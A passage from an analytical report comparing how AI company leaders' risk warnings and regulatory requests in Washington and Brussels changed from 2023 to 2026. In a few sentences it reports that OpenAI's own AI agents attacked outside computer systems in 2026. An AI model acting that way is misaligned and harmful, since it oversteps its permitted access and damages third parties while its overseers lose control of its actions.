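| Musk | Signed the pause letter; six-month pause | 10–20%; "probably pass" SB 1047 | Slower pace |
| Zuckerberg | Did not sign the extinction statement | "Science fiction" scenarios, then new safety concerns; no rule proposed | No statement found |

None of the five leaders clearly stopped mentioning serious risk. Altman and Amodei both changed the remedies they proposed between 2023 and 2025. Altman also began describing the danger less strongly, while Amodei did not. Musk's warnings stayed much the same. Zuckerberg had not publicly endorsed the extinction warning, so he could not have backed away from it.

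### Scoring executives' essays

Pérez-Urbina's study is the most systematic attempt to measure how executives' writing about AI has changed. He examined 14 texts by seven technology leaders for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, excessive trust in technology's power to solve society's problems.

He labelled individual sentences. Some codes mark belief in technology, such as the promise of a utopian future, and others mark how the writer deals with concerns about AI. Each code has a weight of 1 or 2. The adherence score is:

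adherence = weighted pro-technology codes per 1,000 words − weighted counter codes per 1,000 words

In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). Per 1,000 words, these contribute (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points. Responses that reinforce faith in technology add 2, bringing the pro-technology total to 10. If the counter codes total 5, the adherence score is 10 − 5 = 5.

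Pérez-Urbina found that the score rose from the earlier text to the later one for five of the seven authors, and that four of those five also became more one-sided. He names three of the five and states that only Suleyman's score fell after the launch of ChatGPT. The other author whose score did not rise must therefore be the investor Hemant Taneja, whose two texts both came out before ChatGPT.

| Author | Earlier text | Later text | Adherence |
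|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Opinion piece, July 2024 | Personal essay, September 2024 | Rose |
| Amodei | Remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, November 2023 | Essay on AI's benefits, October 2024 | Rose |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Blog post, June 2023 | Manifesto, October 2023 | Rose |
| Vinod Khosla, investor | Blog post, 2017 | Essay, 2024 | Rose |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Opinion piece on regulation, 2020 | Post on the Paris AI summit, 2025 | Rose |
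| Suleyman | Book chapter, 2023 | Magazine article, January 2024 | Fell |
| Taneja, investor | Book chapter, 2018 | Book chapter, 2022 | Did not rise |

These pairs provide little evidence about the labs' shift from 2023 to 2025. Three of the seven authors are investors, and no pair compares those two years. Only one text dates from 2025, and it is paired with one from 2020. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the seven scores would still rise about 23% of the time.

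Pérez-Urbina's choice of texts also means that differences in genre may affect the scores. When an author had written several texts, he preferred two of different types, such as a blog post and an opinion piece. This works for describing the range of someone's writing, but not for measuring change. Altman's score rose sharply in only two months, but Pérez-Urbina warns that such a difference may come from the audience or occasion rather than a change of conviction.

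Amodei's pair shows how much the choice of texts affects the score. The 2023 text, which explained how Anthropic would handle dangerous models, is by far the most sceptical about technology in the corpus. He wrote the 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", to describe what AI could achieve if people dealt with the risks. If the study had paired that essay with "The Adolescence of Technology" instead of the 2023 text, his score would probably have fallen.

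The score also does not measure how much a writer worries about catastrophe. A sentence that acknowledges a risk counts as −1, and one that proposes a technical solution counts as +2. A writer who warns that AI could escape control and then calls for better interpretability research therefore scores +1, higher than a writer who mentions neither and scores zero. Calling for a law instead of research would have brought the first writer's score to −3. The score is more useful for separating technical remedies from political ones, though it mixes that distinction with optimism about the future.

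Pérez-Urbina read the texts more closely and found that in 13 of the 14, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified, managed or resolved it in favour of technology. Only Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no concerns. This supports the view that leaders more often changed the remedy they proposed than stopped talking about risk.

His evidence that leaders began to play down concerns after ChatGPT is weaker. Four of the five texts that played down concerns most appeared after its launch, but so did ten of all fourteen texts, so a random five would include three or four from that period on average. He also notes that 18 of the 19 executives on his initial list did not sign the pause letter, and treats this as a sign that they disagreed with the concern for safety. But at least five of those 18 signed the extinction statement two months later.

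Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, avoids differences in genre by comparing two essays, Altman's from September 2024 and Amodei's from October 2024. Both men conceded that AI had risks but placed them within a story of great progress in which companies like theirs had a central part. The comparison shows that the two leaders could sound alike when they wrote the same kind of text, but it cannot show whether either had changed over time.

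### Sincere, promotional or meant to shape regulation

Critics have suspected that the warnings of 2023 served the companies' interests. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday encouraged investment in AI, weakened calls for regulation and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

They tested the claim about investment and found no evidence for it. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. They also pointed out that many of the people who signed the extinction statement had no commercial interest in AI. (One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

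A later event offers some support for the promotional reading. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his second essay on slowing down, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that relays a Reuters report. A one-day rise doesn't prove that the warning caused it, let alone that Amodei wrote the essay to raise the share price. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies, so neither had a public share price that could respond in this way. Barkett accepts that essays about AI's inevitable progress can support a company's valuation, but considers this explanation incomplete because such essays also help establish their authors as the people entitled to decide how AI develops.

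One version of the suspicion about regulation is that the leaders wanted licences that would keep out smaller rivals. If so, they should have kept asking for them, but OpenAI dropped the idea. This counts against licensing as a lasting strategy, though Altman may have abandoned it once he saw that Congress would not act. The other version is that the leaders wanted to draw attention to distant dangers and avoid rules in the meantime. OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 fits this version better, but Amodei's 2023 call for binding tests does not fit it.

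The best evidence that a warning is sincere is that the speaker began giving it before it could help them or continued when it could hurt them. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before he helped found Anthropic, and he kept warning of them in 2025 while the administration was dismissing such concerns. Altman's warnings became milder that year, then stronger again in 2026 despite what *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes as pushback from President Trump. A wish to please the government cannot easily explain why they became stronger, and the attack by OpenAI's own agents is a more likely cause.

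Companies have also begun to accept some competitive disadvantage for the sake of caution. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh. The researcher Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, called the 14 days wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Over six generations of models, they would add only 12 weeks. A company that acts alone risks falling behind, which could explain why Anthropic committed to a shorter delay than Amodei proposed for everyone. The companies made these choices in 2026, after serious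 incidents, so the choices are weak evidence of what the leaders believed when they signed the extinction statement.

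## The same companies in Brussels and Washington in 2025

In March 2025 the frontier labs told the White House what they wanted from its AI Action Plan, and in July they had to decide whether to sign a European code on AI. Comparing a company's statements to the two governments shows how it addressed different audiences in the same year. The Trump administration wanted fewer rules for AI developers, while the European Union already had a law regulating them. A company that made the same request to both was probably not just saying what its audience wanted to hear.

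### The Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's binding duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe took effect on 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July, is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission), companies that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other means. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

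In the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), those companies promise to write a safety framework, test each model for large-scale risks and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Before release, they must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and no official has to approve a release, so the chapter is not a licence. It is still much more demanding than anything OpenAI or Google proposed to Washington.

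### Who signed and who refused

On 11 July, OpenAI became the second of the leading developers, after France's Mistral, to announce that it would sign the EU code, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Anthropic followed on 21 July, as CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports, and Google on 30 July. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, at first said only that the company was "likely" to sign but still had to read the documents, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Commission now lists 21 companies as full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, but no Chinese developers.

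xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI therefore has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). TipRanks reports that he also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Siemens and Airbus, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". Kaplan did not name a particular safety duty that Meta could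 not accept.

Meta and Google had both criticized a draft of the Code in February. Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* quotes Kaplan calling its requirements "unworkable and technically infeasible" and Google's Kent Walker calling it a "step in the wrong direction". Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer than the first to supporting Europe's economic goals. An analyst who recorded Google as an opponent in February and a supporter in July would miss that the text had changed in between.

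### What each company told the two governments

| | Brussels | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full; wanted simpler rules for start-ups | Voluntary testing; relief from state laws; pressure on countries with stricter copyright rules |
| Anthropic | Signed in full; praised mandatory safety frameworks; asked for flexibility | Required testing if there is evidence of critical national security risks |
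| Google | Signed in full; worried about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets | Voluntary testing; preemption; resistance to foreign rules |
| Meta | Refused to sign | No restrictions on open models; objected to fragmented state rules |
| Microsoft | Signed in full; welcomed direct contact with the AI Office | Voluntary, industry-led standards; laws against deepfake fraud |

The texts differ in type as well as audience. In the Washington filings, the companies answered a broad question at length. They wrote the European statements to announce a decision, and Google's is only three paragraphs long. A topic's absence from a signing statement is therefore weak evidence of the company's position on it.

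OpenAI changed its tone the most. In March, Lehane complained that some American states were copying the EU's regulation of AI, and warned that their laws could impose burdensome requirements and undermine national security. He also criticised the EU's opt-out, which lets copyright holders keep their work out of AI training data. (The opt-out comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, although Meyer (2025) attributes it to the AI Act in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*.) Lehane wanted the US government to prevent "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms.

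Four months later, OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* said that the Code reflected principles the company had always followed. It did not mention copyright, although OpenAI was agreeing to a chapter on the subject. But it asked the EU to assess how its rules affected the supply of AI's "raw materials, including energy and training data", a milder form of the complaint OpenAI had made in March. It also said that regulation had too often received the most attention in Europe and that it was time to "flip the script".

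OpenAI therefore asked both governments for lighter rules and better access to data, but gave different reasons. It told Washington that America had to beat China, and told Europe that it could have AI "of Europe, by Europe, and for Europe". In March it wanted to keep sensitive American data on American soil, and in July it advertised its ability to store European data in the EU. Its frame changed with the audience much more than its position did. (OpenAI also described itself in July as a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, but only governments signed that document.)

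Google raised nearly the same objections in Washington and Brussels. In its filing on the Action Plan, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), it objected to disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets and named the EU as an example. It repeated the concern when it signed the Code.

Google also wanted Washington to promote "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of national security tests and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. Google wanted the American tests to be voluntary, but an American company would have needed the results to avoid further government tests abroad. Under the Code, American companies instead answer to a European regulator.

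Anthropic supported a stronger requirement in Europe than it had proposed in Washington. It praised the Code for setting a baseline through "mandatory" safety frameworks, whereas in its March filing it had only asked the government to encourage companies to share more about their safety work. The difference may reflect timing as much as audience, because by September Anthropic was also backing a legal requirement in California to publish such frameworks.

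Anthropic also asked the EU for flexibility, and gave as an example its recent decision not to require its security to stop sophisticated insiders. The Code requires a company's security goal to cover "insider threats". Anthropic's decision may be compatible with this requirement, because the Code does not specify how sophisticated an insider a company must be able to stop, but the AI Office could reasonably ask whether it is.

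Meta's public statements were the most consistent. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Meta complained to Washington about differing state rules. Meta had made a similar complaint in Europe, in an open letter with Ericsson, Spotify and other companies about "inconsistent regulatory decision making" (GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*). The Code could also be harder for developers of open models to follow, because a signatory must withdraw or recall a model if necessary, which is impossible after people have downloaded it. But Kaplan did not give this as a reason for refusing to sign.

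On copyright, most of the companies accepted European rules while defending looser ones in the United States. In March, AI Progress, a coalition with eight members, told the White House that AI training is fair use. Six of the eight, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later signed the Code's copyright chapter.

### Complying with a law is not the same as wanting it

Most of the contrast between these companies' positions in the two capitals comes from the law rather than from hypocrisy. A company that offers its models in the EU has to obey the AI Act whether or not it supports it, and signing the Code is probably the easiest way to show that it does, although Samwald and colleagues wrote that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A coder should therefore record a signature as a commitment, and should not give OpenAI a +2 for mandatory testing just because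 it signed. Meta refused to sign but has the same legal duties as the other companies, so its refusal is not a refusal to comply.

A company's position has to be judged by what it said about the law. Anthropic's praise for mandatory frameworks counts as support. OpenAI praised the Code but did not say whether the Code's duties should be binding, and Google warned that both the Act and the Code might slow Europe down. Neither OpenAI nor Google suggested that the United States should adopt anything similar.

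A company that has signed an agreement to assess its models before release and report the results to a regulator can't easily claim in Washington that such duties are unworkable. It can still argue that they are a bad idea, or that complying with many different versions in different states would be too costly.

An analyst who reads only American documents will also miss some commitments. OpenAI's revised safety framework of April 2025 weakened its promise of outside access to its models, but three months later the company signed the EU Code, which contains a more specific promise of access for independent evaluators. Under the Code, a company can normally delay publication of those evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

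In February 2026, Anthropic revised its own policy to remove its general promise to pause, but as a signatory of the Code it still promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. Anthropic decides what counts as acceptable, so this promise may constrain it less than the old one did.

The Code also requires companies to include a changelog describing what changed and why whenever they update their safety frameworks. xAI signed the chapter containing this requirement, but Zhu, who counted changes to the frameworks, found that xAI has never published an account of its revisions. xAI may still have kept its promise by giving the AI Office an unpublished changelog.

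### What the companies wanted from the EU in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI began lobbying in Brussels before Altman asked Congress for licensing. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not by itself a high-risk system. *Time* magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI also argued in 2023 that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses.

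On 24 May 2023, eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft law would treat ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

These statements don't flatly contradict his testimony, because the licences he proposed were for systems much more capable than GPT-4. But in Washington he proposed rules based on what the models could do, while in Brussels his company argued for rules based on how people used them. OpenAI made the second argument mostly in private, to officials who were writing a law. Using the Senate testimony alone as the 2023 baseline will therefore probably overstate how far OpenAI had moved by 2025.

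Google and Meta had no such gap. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind opposed classifying general-purpose models as high-risk and wanted the EU to regulate their applications. Google's position was close to this when it addressed the American government in 2023. Meta opposed strict duties for general-purpose models and sought exemptions for open ones. The institute's summaries contain errors about other laws, but its summaries of these two companies' positions are consistent with what the companies said elsewhere.

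### What European lobbying registers disclose

Germany's lobbying register includes some information that American LD-2 reports do not. OpenAI's entry, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), names the AI Act as the law the company wants to influence and describes its aim. It also reports that lobbying in 2024 took staff time equivalent to a fifth of one full-time job and cost between €10,001 and €20,000. Other fields cover the organisation's funding sources, such as state subsidies and membership fees, and the entry links to OpenAI's annual accounts.

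The main problem with American reports is that they do not show which side a company took. A field where companies state their aim could solve this, but OpenAI used it to write that it wanted "innovative and competitive" AI regulation in Germany and Europe. That aim is consistent with wanting to either strengthen or weaken the AI Act.

The EU's register gives each organisation's yearly lobbying costs in broad bands and lists the laws the organisation tries to influence. It also links to records of the organisation's meetings with commissioners and senior officials, whereas an American LD-2 report names only the agencies that lobbyists contacted. The American reports are better for tracking spending because they are more frequent and precise.

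OpenAI's entry in the German register cannot supply the missing baseline data, because the company first registered there in April 2024, four months after EU negotiators had agreed on the main content of the AI Act. The register covers contacts with the German parliament and government, so the small amount OpenAI reported is also a poor measure of its lobbying in Europe as a whole.

### The 2026 amendment

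An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The Code covers a separate set of duties for general-purpose models.

The delay resembles what the 44 European businesses had asked for in the letter that Kaplan cited. OpenAI had also called for simpler rules when it signed the Code, but that request was less specific, since a government can simplify a law without postponing it. The delay is weak evidence of the labs' influence because large European manufacturers and banks wanted one too.

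## Competing explanations for the shifts

Three companies changed their positions between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI moved furthest, from federal licensing to a voluntary partnership. Anthropic weakened its request for mandatory tests. Microsoft went from praising a licensing framework to preferring voluntary standards. Google had opposed a federal AI regulator from the start, and Meta had never called for licences. Critics, journalists and executives have offered several explanations for the shifts, and more than one may be true.

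### Seven explanations

Many observers think the companies wanted to please the Trump administration or feared its anger. Federal officials influence data centre permits, chip exports and government contracts, so a company with large building plans could gain more from the White House's favour than it lost by dropping a request for regulation. The R Street Institute argued in 2025 that the new administration's tone probably contributed to Altman's change of position. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was trying to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes".

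Altman's behaviour fits this explanation. In 2016 he accused Trump of promoting "casual racism, misogyny, and conspiracy theories", according to Fortune (2025). Futurism's *Agnus Amodei* reports that he gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund in late 2024. The following month he posted that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him", according to Nolan (2025).

Amodei thought that Anthropic had suffered for doing the opposite. According to The Daily Beast, he wrote in a staff memo that leaked in March 2026 that the administration disliked the company because it had not donated to Trump, had not given him "dictator-style praise", and had supported AI regulation. He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Fortune, 2026).

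Other observers point to commercial growth and competition. In 2023, licences for future systems would have placed little burden on OpenAI. By April 2025, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to a transcript in The Singju Post, and OpenAI was describing its next models as close to artificial general intelligence. A slow approval process could have delayed those models while a competitor such as DeepSeek caught up. Mark Brakel, speaking as policy director of the Future of Life Institute, said in his talk *The White House AI Action Plan* that the companies had "little other choice, given they act in the interest of their shareholders".

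Some critics doubt that the companies' support for regulation in 2023 was ever firm. Axios wrote in 2026 that AI companies can propose sweeping policies that are unlikely to pass "and still claim they warned Washington". If these critics are right, the support should disappear once a legislator writes an actual bill. Others think the companies wanted rules in order to hold back smaller competitors. Vice President Vance suggested this in Paris in February 2025, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks has described a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. If this explanation is right, a company should keep supporting rules that hurt its rivals more than itself.

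Altman's own explanation is that he changed his mind about regulation. On 11 April 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conference, reminded him on stage of the licensing agency he had proposed and asked whether he still believed in it. Altman replied that he had "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought it was "quite the right policy proposal". Four weeks later he told senators that, having learned more about how the world works, he was more afraid that regulation could go too far (Tech Brew, 2025). He may have lost faith in regulators without worrying less about the technology, since he still named biological terrorism, cyberattacks and loss of control as big risks in his conversation with Anderson.

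New policy staff may also have contributed to the shifts. When Altman proposed his agency in 2023, OpenAI had no registered lobbyist. Lehane, whom Axios calls a "longtime political operative", signed the company's filing two years later. An experienced team could have replaced an executive's improvised answer with requests it thought would succeed. Axios describes Lehane and Anthropic's policy head, Sarah Heck, as architects of their companies' proposals, but does not claim that hiring them changed either company's position.

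A final explanation is that the government asked the companies different questions. In 2023 several senators wanted to discuss licensing, while in 2025 the White House wanted to know how to keep America dominant in AI. If this explanation is right, the companies could have given different answers without changing their views. The R Street Institute's comparison of the two Senate hearings supports both this explanation and the one about goodwill.

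Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | When positions change | Which companies change most | Washington compared with other capitals | If the government changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill or fear of retaliation | After the November 2024 election | Those with the most to gain or lose from the White House | Softer requests in Washington only | Requests follow the new official line |
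| Growth and competition | Gradually, then faster after DeepSeek's R1 | Those for which rules would cost the most | Similar requests everywhere | Little change, unless rules become good for business |
| Support never firm | When a real bill appears | Those that asked for the most in 2023 | Support where there is no draft law, resistance where there is one | Support returns, until the next real bill |
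| Support served incumbents | When rules would hurt the company more than its rivals | Leading labs keep asking for rules | Support wherever rules would burden rivals | Little change |
| Changed beliefs | After new evidence, whoever governs | Depends on what each leader learned | Similar requests everywhere | No change without new evidence |
| New policy staff | After an appointment | Only those that hired | Similar requests wherever the new team works | No change until the staff changes |
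| Different question | When the question changes | All of them, to a similar degree | Answers follow each government's question | Old answers return with the old question |

### Checking the predictions against 2024 and 2025

OpenAI wrote its letter against California's SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden was president and DeepSeek had not yet released R1. The letter is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to please President Trump, a reaction to DeepSeek's model, or a response to the wording of the 2025 request for comment. By July 2024, Anthropic had also stopped asking the government to prescribe tests. OpenAI's opposition fits the commercial explanation, and also the suspicion that its support for regulation would end once there was a real bill.

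The SB 1047 letter accounts for only part of the shift. In it, OpenAI still supported federal regulation and backed Biden's executive order, with its binding reporting duties. Seven months later, the company proposed a partnership with no duties. The election took place between these two texts, so seeking the new administration's goodwill explains this second step better than it explains the opposition to SB 1047. Competition could also explain the second step, because DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office.

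Altman's remarks weaken the part of the commercial explanation that concerns DeepSeek. A month after OpenAI cited the threat from DeepSeek in its White House filing, he told Anderson that DeepSeek's launch "didn't seem to impact" ChatGPT's growth. He had an obvious reason to play down a rival on stage, but OpenAI also had a reason to emphasize the threat when it asked for relief from copyright claims and state laws. DeepSeek probably gave the company a better argument for requests it already wanted to make.

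The exchange with Anderson is also the best evidence that the change in the questions asked does not fully explain OpenAI's shift. Anderson, who was not a government official, asked about the exact proposal Altman had made in 2023, and Altman rejected it. But he added that very advanced models needed external safety testing, perhaps under a framework the companies designed themselves. At the Senate hearing that May, Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough, and he answered, "No, I think some policy is good." So Altman sounded most hostile to regulation when senators asked about approval before release, and milder when they asked about rules in general.

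Anthropic faced the same administration, the same Chinese competitor and the same request for comment as OpenAI, but it asked for stricter rules. It lobbied against the administration-backed moratorium on state AI laws. It also endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, when it had federal business to lose, having won a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million in July. The circumstances the two companies shared cannot explain why they diverged, so the cause must be something else, such as their leaders' beliefs or their willingness to take political risks.

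Anthropic's record does not rule out political pressure, though. Its March 2025 filing was weaker than Amodei's 2023 testimony and opened with the government's phrase about American dominance. The same pressure may have moved both companies, but Anthropic less than OpenAI.

OpenAI had also sought lighter rules in Brussels since 2022, which favours the commercial explanation over a wish to please the White House. That wish explains why OpenAI wrote so much about freedom and China, but it explains less well why the company wanted lighter rules.

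### What the companies asked for when the government changed course

In spring 2026, the Trump administration began to take AI safety seriously. Platformer reported that officials considered Anthropic's new Mythos model a national security risk because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. They discussed reviewing new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their new models. In early June, Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.

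A company that only wanted goodwill should have moved in the same direction as the administration and stopped where it stopped. OpenAI moved in the same direction but went further. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation the day after the order. In OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the company proposed to build a national framework on the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It wanted civilian officials to oversee frontier models, although the White House had given that job to the National Security Agency, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. (Altman praised the order anyway.)

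OpenAI's blueprint still proposed preempting state laws on the same risks, but this time with a federal standard to replace them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it did not make clear what should happen if tests found a model too dangerous to release.

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. The endorsements went against the policy of the White House, which was still trying to stop states from regulating AI. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not supported some of the bills before, but had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

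OpenAI probably gave up less by making those endorsements than it might seem. The California legislature had already passed all four bills. As Lehane describes them, only the one on teenagers' use of companion chatbots puts duties directly on companies like OpenAI. The others concern AI auditors, organisations that assess AI risks, and companies that make synthetic genes or the equipment for producing them. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, although in its 2025 letter to Governor Newsom the company had only urged California to harmonise its rules with others.

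Anthropic also asked for much more than it had in 2025. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to test their most capable models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, and the evaluator would publish a review of their risk reports. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous releases and set out several ways this could work. The rules would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

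| | March 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary testing; preemption without a federal standard | Mandatory federal testing and independent assessment; preemption with a federal standard; state laws until then |
| Anthropic | Required testing if there is evidence of critical national security risks | Mandatory testing and outside evaluation; power to block or deter releases; preemption only under an equally strong federal law |
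| Google | Voluntary testing; preemption | Early access for the government; signed the White House accord; no separate request found |
| Microsoft | Voluntary, industry-led standards | Early access for the government; did not sign the accord |
| Meta | Objected to fragmented state rules | Signed the accord; no separate request found |
| xAI | No filing found | Early access for the government; signed the accord; no separate request found |

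On the −2 to +2 scale used earlier for the companies' positions, OpenAI and Anthropic would both now score +2 on mandatory testing. OpenAI had never before reached that score in a written text.

OpenAI's requests went beyond the administration's voluntary approach, so the company was not just telling officials what they wanted to hear. But the administration's change may have made it safer to ask for rules. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic may have wanted stricter rules in 2025 than they were willing to request. Amodei has said this about Anthropic, but Altman has not said it about OpenAI's 2025 filing.

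The timing also fits Lehane's explanation that OpenAI had changed its beliefs. Models became much more capable in 2026, and OpenAI's own agents attacked outside computer systems. But these attacks also gave the company a reason to repair its reputation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the attacks. If the report is accurate, internal evidence of danger was not enough to change the company's behaviour at the time.

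In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman gave another reason for the earlier shift. "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something," he said of his 2023 testimony. This could explain why he stopped asking for a licensing agency, but not why he called vetting before release "disastrous" or why OpenAI turned to Congress again in 2026, when he still thought it was very hard to get Congress to do anything big.

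New staff are unlikely to be the main cause of OpenAI's shift, because Lehane signed both the March 2025 request for a voluntary partnership and the September 2026 call for mandatory rules. OpenAI did hire Dean Ball, who had written Trump's AI Action Plan, but he was due to start on 6 July, a month after the company published its blueprint.

Commercial interests could explain some of the change in 2026, because formal rules began to look better for business than the government's improvised ones. In June, officials pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its Sol model to about 20 approved partners, according to The Next Web. One senior AI executive told Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime", and an industry association said companies needed a formal process. A company could therefore want predictable rules even if its view of the risks had not changed.

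It is too early to tell whether OpenAI's new support for federal rules is firmer than Altman's was in 2023. Members of Congress were working on several proposals, including a bipartisan draft mentioned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" but did not name a federal bill. The company will have to take a clearer position if a federal bill comes to a vote.

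Both companies' proposals could also protect the leading labs from competition. Axios expected Amodei's proposal to prompt new accusations that Anthropic wanted to "lock in its own dominance" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Like the licence Altman proposed in 2023, both proposals would exempt small start-ups but apply to a challenger that was catching up, so it is unclear from the proposals whether the motive was safety or competitive advantage.

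### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page, legally non-binding accord with Trump. They promised several layers of checks, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. They did not set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

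The accord is weak evidence of what each company wanted. Labs with very different views had also signed President Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. Both sets of signatures mainly show that the companies were willing to accept what the White House presented. This fits the explanations about goodwill and about the government's question. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". By the end of November, he and Altman had both called for stricter limits than it contains.

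### Did the government punish Anthropic?

Fear of retaliation could influence companies even if the government never punished anyone, but two conflicts in 2026 made the threat more credible. In one, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic said the decision cost it billions of dollars in business.

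The courts disagreed about whether designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was retaliation. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected Anthropic's claim that officials had punished it for its views (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

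The second conflict began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had to disable all access to them. Amodei had published his call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models only two days earlier, but the timing does not prove retaliation. The Next Web reports that the order followed a security warning from Amazon's chief executive. OpenAI also faced restrictions that month, although its president had given $25 million to a political committee that supports Trump.

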